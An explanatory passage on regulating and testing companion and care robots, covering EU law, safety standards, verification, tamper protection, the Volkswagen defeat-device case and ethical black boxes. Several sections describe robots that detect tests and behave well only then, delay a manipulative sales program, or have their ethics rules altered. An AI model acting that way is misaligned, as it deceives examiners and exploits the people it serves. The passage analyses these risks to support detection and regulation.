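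The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) fears that workers will lose protection. In Social Europe, it gives the hypothetical example of a forklift truck whose AI fails to recognise a man stepping out from behind some boxes. The emergency brake does not engage, the driver stops just in time, and there is no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. The ETUC argues that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication, and that standards cannot create protection that the law does not guarantee.

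The unions are at least partly right about duplication. The preamble to the amending law itself describes how the AI Act lets companies fit AI checks into their existing risk and quality systems. The change still saves some effort, because a small manufacturer would otherwise have had to read both laws and work out where they overlapped.

The unions' complaint about a gap until 2028 is weaker, because the same law also postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in products to 2 August 2028. If machinery had stayed in Section A, its manufacturers would have had the same two years without those requirements. But under Section A, the requirements would have taken effect on that date unless lawmakers postponed them again. Now they depend on the Commission finishing its work on time and on neither Parliament nor the member governments objecting.

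If the forklift's braking system is self-evolving, the EU's Machinery Regulation already requires it to record data about its safety decisions and keep them for a year. But the regulation allows those records to be used only to show a national authority that the machine complies, so the driver or his union could not simply ask to see them.

The move could also weaken the ban on manipulation if the amended AI Act is read literally. The Act lists the only articles that apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, and Article 5, which contains the bans, is not on the list. The companion robot's conversation software is probably not high-risk, so the ban would still cover it. But a company might use one self-evolving model both to avoid people's feet and to talk to them, then claim that the whole model is exempt from the ban as high-risk AI in machinery. A court may well reject a reading under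 which more dangerous systems face fewer prohibitions. Lawmakers could have avoided the question by adding Article 5 to the list.

### What the robot safety standards test

The Machinery Regulation sets general goals, and harmonised standards provide most of the technical detail, as EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU* explains. A robot that follows one of these standards is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. European standards bodies often adopt standards from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, which has written or is writing three that matter here.

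ISO 10218 covers industrial robots and the installations that companies build around them. It deals with hazards such as crushing, unexpected starts and failed stops, and with people and robots working side by side. The 2025 revision adds security requirements for cases where an attack could make a robot physically dangerous. The standard does not apply to consumer products or healthcare robots.

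ISO 13482 applies more closely to companion robots. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile servants and machines that carry people, and a revision widens the scope to service robots in general. The standard recognises that a robot may hurt somebody by making a wrong decision on its own. That kind of fault would include a servant robot mistaking bleach for juice, but not a robot correctly identifying when its owner is most likely to buy something.

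The third standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial robots that must balance actively, such as two-legged humanoids, and should appear in 2028. Engineers usually make a dangerous robot safe by cutting its power, but a humanoid without power falls over and could injure someone nearby. Humanoids are already on sale in large numbers, so their makers will have gone several years without a dedicated standard for this problem.

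None of the three includes a test for manipulation or for whether a robot serves its owner or its maker. BS 8611 lists deception among the risks designers should consider, but because it is guidance, it sets no criterion for failing a robot.

A loyalty test would not be hard to design. An examiner could have the owner ask the robot which of two equally good fall alarms to buy, one cheaper than the other, and then repeat the test changing only which alarm the robot's maker sells. A loyal robot would recommend the cheaper alarm every time, while a disloyal one would switch to whichever alarm its maker sells. The same method would expose the competitive robot in the shell game, which behaves well only while its own interests match the player's.

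Manipulation is harder to test for because the examiner also needs to know what the owner would have decided without it. In the earlier example, a sad goodnight raised subscription renewals from 60% to 70%. An examiner could not detect that effect from a single conversation. To have an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard, the examiner would need roughly 350 customers who heard the sad goodnight and 350 who heard the plain one. The company may well have run this comparison already, so asking for its results would be much cheaper.

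### Voluntary certificates and the American approach

The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, runs an ethics certification programme called CertifAIEd. Assessors examine an AI system against criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. They might notice a hidden sales motive when they assess transparency, but manipulation is not a separate category. Companies can sell a robot without this certificate. The City of Vienna was an early recipient, for office software. Few companion robots, if any, are advertised as certified.

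The certificate is less useful to buyers when few robot makers get it. Suppose that 90 of 100 makers are honest, and that only honest ones can pass. If two get certified, 10 of the remaining 98 are dishonest, or about 10%, so a buyer learns almost nothing from a missing certificate. If 80 get certified, 10 of the remaining 20 are dishonest, so a missing certificate is a serious warning. An unscrupulous company therefore benefits when honest competitors don't apply.

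In the United States, most robots need no government approval before sale, though some products, such as many medical devices, do need clearance. The Consumer Product Safety Commission acts mainly after sale, through recalls. Toys must pass laboratory tests for dangers such as lead and small parts. The maker of Kumma, a talking teddy bear, therefore had to show that the bear had no small parts a child could choke on, but did not have to show that it wouldn't explain how to light a match.

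A European maker that assesses its own robot does not need anyone's approval either, but it must write a risk assessment and sign a declaration, and investigators can use both against it later.

### What a mathematical proof can establish

Testing checks only a sample of a robot's behaviour, whereas formal verification uses mathematics to cover every case that a model of the robot allows. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield applied formal verification in 2015 to the consequence engine, the forerunner of the Ethical Layer. They rewrote the engine in a programming language suited to verification and modelled its world as a small grid containing a robot, people and holes. Model-checking software then examined the possible runs and confirmed that the engine chose actions according to its ethical ranking, in which letting a person fall into a hole is worse than bumping into them.

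The proof is stronger evidence than any number of successful trials, but it applies only to the grid. A real robot's wheels can slip, and its cameras can lose track of people. The proof also doesn't check whether the engine's predictions are correct. If the engine wrongly predicts that a woman will stop at the edge of the hole, it can follow its ranking perfectly and still let her fall.

A robot can satisfy such a proof and still fail at its job. Each time the 2014 rescue robot switched between the two people heading for the hole, its new choice may have been the highest-ranked one at that moment. To rule out the dithering, the researchers would have had to prove something about the whole rescue, such as that the robot always reaches at least one person in time.

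The usefulness of a proof therefore depends on which property the engineers prove. The ethical, competitive and aggressive robots in the shell game all choose the action with the highest score, so proving that a robot does this would certify the aggressive robot along with the ethical one. A better property would be that the robot never points at the wrong button. The ethical and competitive robots have this property if someone tells them which button is correct, but the aggressive robot does not.

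A proof applies to only one version of a program. If the maker proves that the ethical robot never points at the wrong button and then adds a minus sign to the scoring code, the proof no longer covers the software that customers run. An inspector would have to check that the software in the robot matches the version in the proof, and repeat the check after every update.

Engineers cannot currently prove much about how a large trained model will treat people, because it contains no readable rules. They could verify a small, separate module that blocks certain actions regardless of the model's output. This would work for a rule such as "never move the arm faster than a set speed", but "never exploit a user's loneliness" is much harder to express in terms a program can check.

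### How many tests are enough

When proof is impossible, examiners have to rely on trying the robot out. Let *p* be the probability that a randomly chosen situation triggers a harmful behaviour. The probability that *n* independent tests trigger it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a robot behaves unethically in 1 situation in 10,000, 300 tests have only about a 3% chance (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰) of revealing it. Examiners would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance. If the robot passes all 300 tests, they can be reasonably confident only that it behaves unethically in fewer than 1 situation in 100.

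A fault that causes harm in about one of every 10,000 situations still matters in a popular product. If 100,000 robots each meet 100 situations a day, they meet 10 million in total, and the fault causes about 1,000 harmful incidents every day.

An examiner could run 30,000 tests overnight on a computer if each one were a short question to a language model. If each test took 20 minutes, which is roughly how long the Alilo bunny's safeguards took to weaken, one robot working day and night would need 10,000 hours, or more than a year. Ten identical robots could finish in about six weeks.

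Examiners can find harmful behaviour with far fewer tests by choosing situations that are likely to cause it. Suppose a robot behaves harmfully in 1 in 50 conversations with a lonely person after supper. About 150 such conversations would give a 95% chance of finding the behaviour. The examiners have to guess correctly which situations to test, so a psychologist or a former salesman could save them thousands of tests.

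Examiners also have to recognise the behaviour when they see it. If they notice a subtle sales pitch only half the time, they need 60,000 random tests instead of 30,000. The aggressive shell-game robot is easy to spot because everyone can see which button wins, but many examiners might miss a robot that recommends a slightly unsuitable alarm in a kind voice.

### Robots that recognise the test

All these calculations assume that the robot behaves the same way in a test as in a home. A defeat device is a function that detects a test and makes the product behave well only during it, like the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars. If the harmful behaviour never appears during tests, *p* is zero in those tests, and no number of them will reveal it.

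A companion robot could use many clues to detect that it was being tested. A test robot has a new account, no purchase history and perhaps a laboratory's internet address, and its user may ask about matches, knives and pills within five minutes. Even without detecting the test, the maker might evade it by programming the robot to wait 90 days before trying to sell anything, then telling inspectors that the delay was meant to let customers settle in.

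Dubiński and colleagues found that a retrained model can also pass the standard tests but misbehave elsewhere without anyone planning it. Testers would see a good result whether or not the maker was lying.

Buying samples from ordinary shops, as PIRG did with its toys, prevents the maker from preparing a special robot for the examiners. In EU type-examination, by contrast, the maker gives the notified body access to a specimen, although the body may ask for more. A bought robot can still detect that it is in a laboratory, so some of the samples should spend several months in real homes with volunteers who have agreed to have their conversations recorded. This would be slow and fairly expensive, and the results would probably come too late to delay the launch.

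Unannounced visits help against a company that builds good robots for the examiners and worse ones for its customers. The European Union's rules for full quality assurance allow a notified body to arrive without warning and test products on the spot. Its rules for type-examination do not provide for such visits, so a company with something to hide would presumably choose type-examination. Lawmakers could remove this advantage by allowing surprise visits under every procedure. But a visit would do little against a defeat device installed in every robot the company makes.

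Reading the source code is the most direct way to find behavior that a robot is programmed to start later. For example, a line that switches on a sales program after 90 days is easy to understand once an examiner has located it. The examiner could also run the same conversation twice, changing only the age of the account, and see whether the robot's answers change. This test would require the company to let outsiders set the robot's clock and edit its stored history.

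A trained model may have no line of code that reveals an unethical design, so the examiner would need the instructions the maker adds, a sample of the training data, and the measure the training was meant to increase. Thousands of training examples that reward the robot for selling to sad customers would be better evidence of what it was designed to do than a month of polite conversations in a laboratory.

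European authorities may not get access to a robot's training data. The Machinery Regulation requires the technical file to describe the data behind some sensor-controlled safety functions, but not to contain it. Article 74 of the AI Act gives authorities access to the training data of high-risk systems, but it is not among the articles that the European Union has told the Commission to carry over into the machinery rules. The Commission could still try to include such access when it drafts the delegated acts. Even then, the access would cover only high-risk safety systems, so the companion robot's sales program would remain private.

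Many robots also depend on software that runs on the maker's servers. An examiner could read all the code in the robot and find nothing wrong, because the instructions to look sad come from those servers. The company could keep the server software harmless until the robot was certified, then change it.

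## Keeping the constraints in place after sale

A certified robot can also change without its maker's help. In 2018 Vanderelst and Winfield worried that users and technicians might change a robot's ethics settings, and that intruders might alter the rules of a whole fleet. Security researchers had already broken into cars to expose their weaknesses, and they have since found weaknesses in commercial robots.

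### Locking the rules

The simplest protection is to have no adjustable ethics settings. Vanderelst and Winfield imagine rules in a script that people can open and edit, so a technician could do damage without knowing how to program. Even a setting that looks harmless can matter. In the shell-game example, a technician might raise the threshold for acting from 0.2 to 0.95, perhaps because the robot kept interrupting people. The robot would then never help, even with the rule about the player's welfare still in place, because its best and worst scores differ by only about 0.924.

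Vanderelst and Winfield would hard-code the rules, writing them into the program itself, where users and support engineers can't access them. The maker would have to replace the program to correct a mistake, such as the "ethical" robot's indifference to whether the player wins. A chip that nobody can rewrite would stop intruders from changing the program, but it would also stop the maker from correcting mistakes. Most makers will therefore want a way to send software updates, which an intruder can try to exploit.

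Encryption makes the rules unreadable without a key. But the robot needs that key to follow the rules, so someone who takes the robot apart may find it. Encryption also hides the rules from owners and inspectors, and readability is one of the main advantages of explicit rules. It does little harm if a burglar knows that a care robot must respect a patient's refusal, as long as he can't delete the rule.

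Digital signatures, which Vanderelst and Winfield do not discuss, protect against changes more directly. The maker uses a private key to calculate a signature for each new version of the software. The robot holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't produce them. If somebody adds a minus sign to the software, the signature no longer matches and the robot refuses to install it. The rules can stay readable. The robot should repeat the check whenever it starts. It should also refuse old versions, because the maker's signature remains valid even on a version with a known fault.

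To carry out Vanderelst and Winfield's check with a secure server, the robot could calculate a short fingerprint of its rules, and the server would compare it with the fingerprint of the approved version. The part of the robot that calculates the fingerprint needs its own protection, or an intruder could make the robot send the approved fingerprint while following altered rules.

The robot also has to check its rules often. If it checks once a day and an attack can come at any time, it will follow altered rules for 12 hours on average before the next check. If every robot in a fleet of 100,000 is attacked once, that adds up to 1.2 million hours.

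### What to do when the check fails

A failed check disables the robot in the 2016 version of Vanderelst and Winfield's proposal, but only turns off the ethical rules in the 2018 version. Most failed checks will probably have innocent causes, since even a server that works 99.9% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year.

A care robot might be halfway through lifting a patient from her bed into a wheelchair when the check fails. If disabling the robot cuts power to its motors, its arms may go limp and drop her. If brakes lock the arms instead, she hangs in the air until somebody comes, and the robot may be unable to call for help because its connection is down.

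Under the 2018 version, the robot finishes the lift using its ordinary balance and force controls. If she changes her mind and asks to go back to bed, it no longer has the rule that would make it comply, but an unwanted minute in a wheelchair is much better than a fall. The danger is greater if the connection stays down for a week, because the robot will go on feeding her and giving her medicine without any rule about refusal.

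A driverless car at 110 km/h travels about 31 metres a second. If a failed check shut down the computer that steers it, the car could leave the road on the next bend. If the car braked hard in its lane instead, it would stop in about 70 metres, possibly with a lorry close behind. Because the whole fleet depends on one server, this could happen to many cars at once. Someone could block a city's roads just by cutting off the server, without altering any rules.

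The 2018 version is safer for the car because the car loses only its rules for choosing between harms, which it is unlikely to need before the next exit. If an intruder has altered those rules, turning them off is the right response.

Vanderelst and Winfield could have improved both versions by distinguishing a missing reply from a failed check. If the robot can't reach the server, its rules are probably intact, so it could keep using the last confirmed version for a few days. If the server replies that the rules don't match, the robot should stop using them. A care robot would then put the patient down gently, refuse to start another lift and call a person, while a car would drive to a safe place and stop. None of this would help if the intruder had also replaced the software that handles failures.

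The European Union's Machinery Regulation will soon forbid the most dangerous of these responses in care robots. It requires makers to ensure that losing power or a network connection does not create a hazard, and in particular that nothing the machine is holding falls. A robot that dropped a patient because the Wi-Fi failed would clearly break the regulation, but one that only lost its rule about refusal might not, unless somebody was likely to get hurt as a result.

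### The maker holds the keys

All these protections depend on the honesty of whoever holds the keys. Suppose the companion robot's maker wants it to look sad when its owner declines an offer. The company can add a line to the fixed program that makes the robot do this, encrypt and sign the program, and register the new fingerprint on its server as the approved version. The robot will then pass every check, and it would fail if an honest technician removed the line.

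A regulator could require an independent body to co-sign every change to the ethical rules. This would help protect against a thief who had stolen the company's key or an employee acting alone. It would offer less protection against the company itself, which could build robots that accept its signature alone, or put the sales pitch in the conversation instructions on its server without changing the protected rules. Requiring a second signature would also delay urgent corrections.

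### Europe's rules on tampering

The Machinery Regulation requires makers to identify the software and data that a robot's compliance with the safety requirements depends on, and to protect them against accidental or deliberate corruption. The robot must be able to show which safety software it is running, and must collect evidence of any change to its software, whether legitimate or not. Neither operators nor the robot itself, as it learns, may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard. This restriction is close to Vanderelst and Winfield's ban on adjustable settings, but it lets an owner choose how much her care robot tells her family.

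Makers must also design control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks by third parties. These rules may protect the owner of the companion robot if someone hacks the robot's arm, but they won't protect her from a dishonest sales pitch, because the maker is not a third party and its sales program is not safety software.

Under the Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a robot takes on the maker's duties, including the conformity assessment. The definition is narrow, covering only changes that the maker did not foresee or plan and that create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. The change must also require either new protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Fitting a longer arm that could tip the robot over would probably qualify.

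Suppose instead that a repair shop adds a minus sign to a care robot's scoring rule. The robot becomes dangerous, but removing the minus sign fixes it without a new guard or stronger frame. So the definition, read literally, does not cover the shop, even though it made the kind of change that Vanderelst and Winfield warned about. Importers and distributors face a stricter test, since they take on the maker's duties if their modification might affect compliance. An owner who modifies her robot for her own non-professional use is exempt even if the modification is substantial.

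The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of products that connect to a device or network, is broader than the Machinery Regulation in some ways. It covers the Kumma bear, which the Regulation doesn't cover. It also covers the maker's server software if the product needs that software to perform one of its functions, so the companion robot's maker can't avoid the Act by keeping the conversation program on its own computers.

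The Act excludes cars and medical devices, so it may not cover a patient-lifting robot. But Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* points out that it may cover car diagnostic devices and aftermarket car software. The Act could therefore cover the tool a technician uses to change a car's settings, even though it excludes the car.

The two laws take effect in stages:

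| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: makers must report exploited weaknesses and severe incidents |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation: protection against corruption, and maker's duties for those who substantially modify a machine |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: security requirements, duties on those who modify products and sell them, and reporting by organisations that support open-source software |

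A maker that learns an intruder is altering its companion robots must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Both go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a portal described in Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). If the intruder exploited a weakness in the robot, a final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For a severe incident, it is due a month after the fuller notification. The maker must also tell the affected users.

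Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* gives the example of a severe incident in which an attacker takes over the channel a maker uses to release security updates. This is also one of the easiest ways to imagine somebody altering a whole fleet of robots. The reporting deadlines run from when the maker is reasonably certain that an incident has happened. A company that didn't want to report could therefore delay them by investigating slowly, although it is supposed to make its initial assessment as soon as possible.

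A maker doesn't have to report a weakness that a researcher finds before any malicious actor has used it. It also doesn't have to report an owner unlocking her own robot, because a weakness counts as actively exploited only if someone used it without the system owner's permission. A maker that signs its own harmful update would probably say there was no attack to report.

From 11 December 2027, makers will also have to control access to their products, protect the data in them and fix weaknesses without delay. They will have to do this for at least five years, or for as long as people are likely to use the product if that is shorter. They must also protect programs and settings against changes "not authorised by the user". The companion robot's owner could argue that she never authorised an update that taught it to look sad. The company would probably reply that she had tapped "accept" on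 its terms.

Makers must also, where technically feasible, supply security updates separately from updates that change what a product does. This may help her more, because she could then refuse a new sales feature without leaving her robot open to intruders.

An owner may have to buy a new robot to benefit from the security requirements of the EU Cyber Resilience Act. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* explains that products put on the market before 11 December 2027 have to meet those requirements only if they are substantially modified after that date. The Act's reporting duties already apply to these older products.

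The Act defines substantial modification more broadly than the Machinery Regulation does. It includes any change after sale that affects compliance with the security requirements or alters the purpose for which the product was assessed. Someone who makes such a change takes on the maker's duties only if they also make the product available on the market. A business that turned used care robots into security robots and sold them would therefore take on those duties, but a technician who altered a customer's robot and returned it might not.

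### China's 29-digit identity code

When an inspector finds an altered robot, she needs to know who made it and how to find others like it. China is introducing a 29-digit code for every humanoid robot, which will follow it from production to disposal, as the Italian news site TGcom24 reports. The code has four parts:

- two digits for the country of production
- four for the company
- six for the model
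- 17 for the serial number

Chinese standards bodies worked on the rules and helped create a data platform, which the industry ministry will run. The leading manufacturers have begun issuing the codes. Four digits are enough for 10,000 companies, and China has just over 500 making these robots. If a model proves dangerous, the authorities can use the code to identify its maker and the individual robots to recall.

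The code has no digits for the software version. If somebody adds a minus sign to a robot's scoring rule, its code stays the same, so an inspector who reads only the code can't tell an altered robot from an intact one.

The ministry could make the code more useful by recording the approved software's fingerprint alongside it. An inspector with a reliable way to read the robot's software could then compare its fingerprint with the approved one and detect an intruder's changes. But the approved fingerprint would presumably come from the maker, so the comparison wouldn't reveal a harmful rule that the maker had put there itself. A tamper-proof identifier, which China's proposed ethics standard would require, would stop a later owner from swapping the code, but it wouldn't reveal such a rule either.

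### What locks cost

Locks that stop saboteurs from changing a robot's settings also stop honest repairers. A technician who replaces a worn motor in a robot's shoulder may need to recalibrate the arm, which means changing a setting. If only the maker can approve the change, the owner has to pay the maker's price and wait for an appointment. That would be especially hard on someone who needs the robot to get out of bed.

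Under the 2016 version of the server check, a robot would also stop working for good if its maker went bankrupt and turned off the server. Once the Cyber Resilience Act fully applies, a company that is closing down will have to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users, but it will not have to hand over its keys. Lawmakers could require makers to deposit their keys with a trustee so that another firm could take over the updates.

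A maker can also use locks to protect its income. The old woman would own the robot but need the company's permission to change it. The company could reject a rival's fall alarm on security grounds, or stop supporting a robot that still works to sell a new one. If the robot checks its rules every hour, the company also learns when the robot is switched on.

Locking a robot's software would also shut out researchers. Vanderelst and Winfield needed control of their robot's software to make it aggressive, and PIRG's researchers had to switch Kumma, a toy bear, to another model to see it give worse answers. A lock would have protected children from that switch, but it would also have kept the researchers from seeing how easily the bear's behaviour could change.

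The Machinery Regulation exempts machines specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories. That exemption would not cover a companion robot that a university bought in a shop to study its sales pitch. The Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to provide a contact address for people who find weaknesses and to have a policy for handling their reports. This helps a researcher who has already found a weakness, but it doesn't require the maker to let her search for one.

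The conflict is sharpest for open-source robots, whose software anyone may read, change and share. The original developer can sign a version, but people are free to build a robot that accepts other versions. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover free and open-source software that nobody monetises. Organisations that give sustained support to open-source products meant for commercial use have lighter duties than manufacturers, but they must, for example, keep a cybersecurity policy. A company that sells a robot with open-source components must still take care that the components don't make it insecure.

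An open-source robot is easier for an abusive housemate to alter, but its maker would have more trouble hiding a sales trick in software that strangers can read. The best compromise is probably to lock the few limits that protect other people, such as the maximum force of an arm, and let the owner read the remaining rules and change them with her own key. The robot could display a notice of any changes so that a visiting nurse or a later buyer would know. Makers would lose some control over repairs and accessories, so many probably wouldn't offer this unless the law required it.

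## Finding violations and penalising them

A maker that holds its robots' signing keys can sign a harmful update, and the robots will still pass every check. Somebody outside the company then has to discover the update, prove what it does and penalise the company heavily enough to make it regret the update. American regulators and prosecutors eventually did this in the Volkswagen case, the best-documented example of a maker programming a product to pass its test.

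### How Volkswagen's cars recognised a test

In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a 2-litre diesel engine for the United States, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful exhaust gases, were about to take effect. The company later admitted in the US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* that its supervisors had realised they couldn't build an engine that met the limits and also attracted enough customers. They had engineers write software that made the engine meet the limits only during emissions tests.

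The test was easy to recognise because a technician put the car on rollers and drove it through a pattern of speeds that the regulators had published. When the software detected that pattern, it ran the emission controls properly. On the road it weakened them, and the car emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount.

Engineers at Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, did something similar with a 3-litre engine. When the car was on the road, their software injected less of the urea solution that removes nitrogen oxides. This allowed a smaller tank for the solution, a bigger boot and longer gaps between services.

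Some of Volkswagen's engineers objected in 2006. A supervisor heard them out, told them to go ahead and essentially advised them not to get caught.

In 2012 the cheating software began to cause failures in the cars' exhaust systems. Engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, which the hardware could not withstand for long. They reprogrammed the cars to start in road mode and switch only when they detected a test. To make detection more reliable, they added a check for whether the steering wheel was being turned, since nobody turns it when a car is on rollers. Volkswagen installed the update in older cars during maintenance and told customers that it was an improvement.

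### How road measurements exposed it

In March 2014 Volkswagen employees learned of a West Virginia University study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. The researchers had measured the exhaust of three diesel cars on ordinary roads, and the two Volkswagens emitted up to about 40 times the limit. The software could not recognise this test because the cars were being driven normally.

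The measurements showed a discrepancy but not its cause. California's air regulator spent more than a year questioning Volkswagen about it in increasing detail. The company blamed driving patterns and technical problems, and offered repairs that it knew did not address the real cause. In March 2015, Audi employees told the regulator that the 3-litre cars did not have the same problem, and the regulator approved them the next day.

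The regulators put pressure on Volkswagen by threatening to withhold the certificates it needed to sell its 2016 models. On 19 August 2015, a Volkswagen employee disobeyed his supervisors' instructions and told California regulators that some cars treated emissions differently on rollers. Two weeks later, the company admitted using a defeat device. The federal Environmental Protection Agency issued its public notice of violation on 18 September, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

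By then, Volkswagen had sold about 585,000 of these cars in the United States, including Audis and Porsches. That month, it said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

### What Volkswagen paid

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in March 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars by means of false statements. It paid $4.3 billion in civil and criminal penalties, which the Los Angeles Times (2017) called the largest that the US government had ever levied on a carmaker. The newspaper put the total cost of the scandal at about $21 billion, including repairs and buybacks. Volkswagen itself put the cost at €31.3 billion in March 2020.

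Prosecutors based Volkswagen's criminal fine on the harm. They estimated the loss at $8.5 billion, after halving it because neither side could be sure of winning at trial. Following the sentencing guidelines, they multiplied that by between two and four, for a range of about $17 billion to $34 billion. They took roughly 20% off the bottom of the range because Volkswagen had cooperated, then subtracted $11 billion that it was already paying to customers and for environmental repair, which left a fine of $2.8 billion. The fine, the $1.5 billion civil penalty and the $11 billion brought Volkswagen's American bill to about $26,000 per car.

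The plea agreement did not protect individuals. In 2017 American courts sentenced James Liang, an engineer who worked on the software, to 40 months in prison, and Oliver Schmidt, a manager, to seven years. IAV, an engineering contractor that helped design the software, agreed to pay a $35 million criminal penalty, according to the US Department of Justice. In May 2025 a German court convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud and gave two of them prison sentences.

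Vanderelst and Winfield compared an unscrupulous robot maker with Volkswagen and hoped that fear for its reputation would restrain such a company. Volkswagen's case gives that hope little support, because its group sold more vehicles than any other carmaker in 2016, the year after the emissions scandal broke. The fines and compensation it owed seem to have hurt it much more than the damage to its reputation.

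The threat of penalties also failed to make Volkswagen confess. In April 2014 employees gave a supervisor a presentation that included the possible fines per car, which were substantial, but supervisors went on hiding the software for another 16 months. A large penalty may deter a company from cheating, but it also gives a company that is already cheating a reason to hide it.

### What carries over to robots

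A companion robot's maker could copy much of Volkswagen's method for cheating tests. The robot could treat a new account as a sign that it was being tested, as Volkswagen's software did with a still steering wheel. The company could also make this detection more accurate through an overnight software update and describe the update as an improvement.

Regulators could copy an American rule that required carmakers to list and justify every part of a design that changed how the emission controls worked in response to something it sensed, such as speed or temperature. Any such part that weakened the controls in normal driving without a good reason was an illegal defeat device, and a car with one could not get a certificate. Regulators could similarly require robot makers to list every signal that changes what their robots sell or recommend, such as the age of the account, the hour or the owner's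 mood. An inspector who found an unlisted signal would have proof of a breach without having to show that anybody was harmed. The rule would work best for signals that engineers program deliberately, because a trained model may respond to thousands of details that its maker doesn't know about.

The comparison with Volkswagen is weaker for measurement. Nitrogen oxides have a legal limit, and an instrument in the back of a car can show that the exhaust is at 40 times that limit, but no instrument measures manipulation. Road tests of two cars were enough to cast suspicion on Volkswagen, whereas an investigator might need hundreds of customers to detect the effect of a robot's sad goodnight on sales. The maker could also use its server to make robots behave differently for each customer, so a tester's robot might behave well while a neighbour's did not.

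Investigators may also find less evidence of intent. Volkswagen's engineers discussed their software in emails and meetings, but if a robot learned to look sad because that increased sales, there might be no email suggesting it.

Most companion robots don't need a certificate from a public authority, so regulators also couldn't threaten to withhold the next year's certificate.

### The ethical black box

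Aircraft have carried flight recorders since 1958, and modern ones record more than 1,000 measurements. In 2017 Winfield and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed an equivalent for robots, called the ethical black box. It records what the robot sensed, decided and did, so that people can investigate incidents. Charisi and colleagues stress that it should also record the internal states of the robot's ethical software, because investigators need them to find out why the robot made a wrong decision.

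In the shell game, a recording of the robot's movements would show only that it had pointed left. If the box also recorded the q of each action, an investigator could see that the robot had predicted all five outcomes and chosen the worst one for the player, and could therefore distinguish an aggressive robot from an ethical one that someone had told the wrong answer.

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, published a draft standard for the recorder. One record in the box identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person with contact details. The others hold operational data with the date and time:

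- what each motor was told to do and what it actually did
- readings from touch, temperature and other sensors
- sound clips and camera images
- text that the robot received and text that it gave in reply
- a code for each decision, with the reason

Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. When the recorder is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

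The draft would help after an accident, but an unscrupulous maker could comply with it and record almost nothing useful. All the operational fields are optional, including the robot's decisions and the reasons for them. The maker also writes the decision codes, so it could label a sales pitch "safety reminder". The robot's words would be harder to disguise, so a regulator that wanted to detect manipulation should probably start by making that field compulsory.

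The draft protects each record with a checksum, a short number calculated from the contents. It specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, which can reveal accidental damage but not deliberate editing, because anyone who alters the record can calculate a new checksum to match. A digital signature would be better if someone other than the maker held the key.

A box that overwrites old records can lose the evidence of slow harms. If it has room for a million records and writes one every second, it holds less than 12 days. That is enough to investigate a fall, but not a sales campaign that starts after 90 days and runs for a year. The box could keep conversations for longer than motor readings, since text takes up little space. But it would then hold a year of an old woman's private conversations, which her insurer might want to read. Encrypting the box so that it opens only with her permission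 or a court order would reduce that risk.

### Transparency levels and mock accidents

A buyer or regulator who wants more than the draft's minimum can use IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. It defines levels from 0 (none) to 5 for each of five groups: users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For users, a robot at level 3 can explain on request what it has just done, and one at level 4 can also explain what it would do in a given situation. The standard doesn't require a particular level, but a hospital could write "level 4 for users" into a contract and then check whether the robot meets it.

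Separate levels are useful because a robot can be transparent to one group but not to another. The companion robot might give its owner a charming explanation of every suggestion but give investigators no information. Its explanation could also be false, so an investigator would want to compare it with the black box's records. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues suggest that a robot could use its own box to answer its owner's questions, though they note that this would break the rule that data flows only from the robot to the box.

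Jirotka, Winfield and others have staged accidents to try out investigations. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which volunteers acted out an accident, with one of them wearing a powered frame that supports the upper body. Others then interviewed the victim and the witnesses and compared their accounts with the black-box data to establish what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again.

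Combining the two kinds of evidence makes sense because a witness may remember that the wearer was reaching for something, which the sensors can't show, while the box may show that a motor moved before the wearer did. But the people who staged the accident knew that it had happened and when. A woman who has paid too much for a fall alarm doesn't know there is anything to investigate, so investigators of a manipulative robot would first need someone to report a problem.

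### Inspectors and whistleblowers

In the European Union, national market surveillance authorities can start an investigation themselves. A 2019 regulation lets them inspect a company's premises unannounced, buy products under a false identity and take them apart to obtain evidence. They can demand access to a product's embedded software when they need it to check compliance, and can order a recall. These powers are fairly well suited to finding a hidden sales program. An inspector could buy a robot in the name of an 80-year-old widow and leave it running in a flat for six months. But the authorities also have to check ladders, chargers and toys, and few are likely to spend six months on one robot unless they already suspect it.

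An employee can tell investigators where to look. Suppose that 20 people at a company know about a hidden program and that each has a 3% chance per year of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is about 46% within a year (1 − 0.97²⁰) and about 70% within two. Volkswagen's secret lasted some nine years after engineers first objected. Employees evidently don't decide independently, because they watch what happens to colleagues who speak up.

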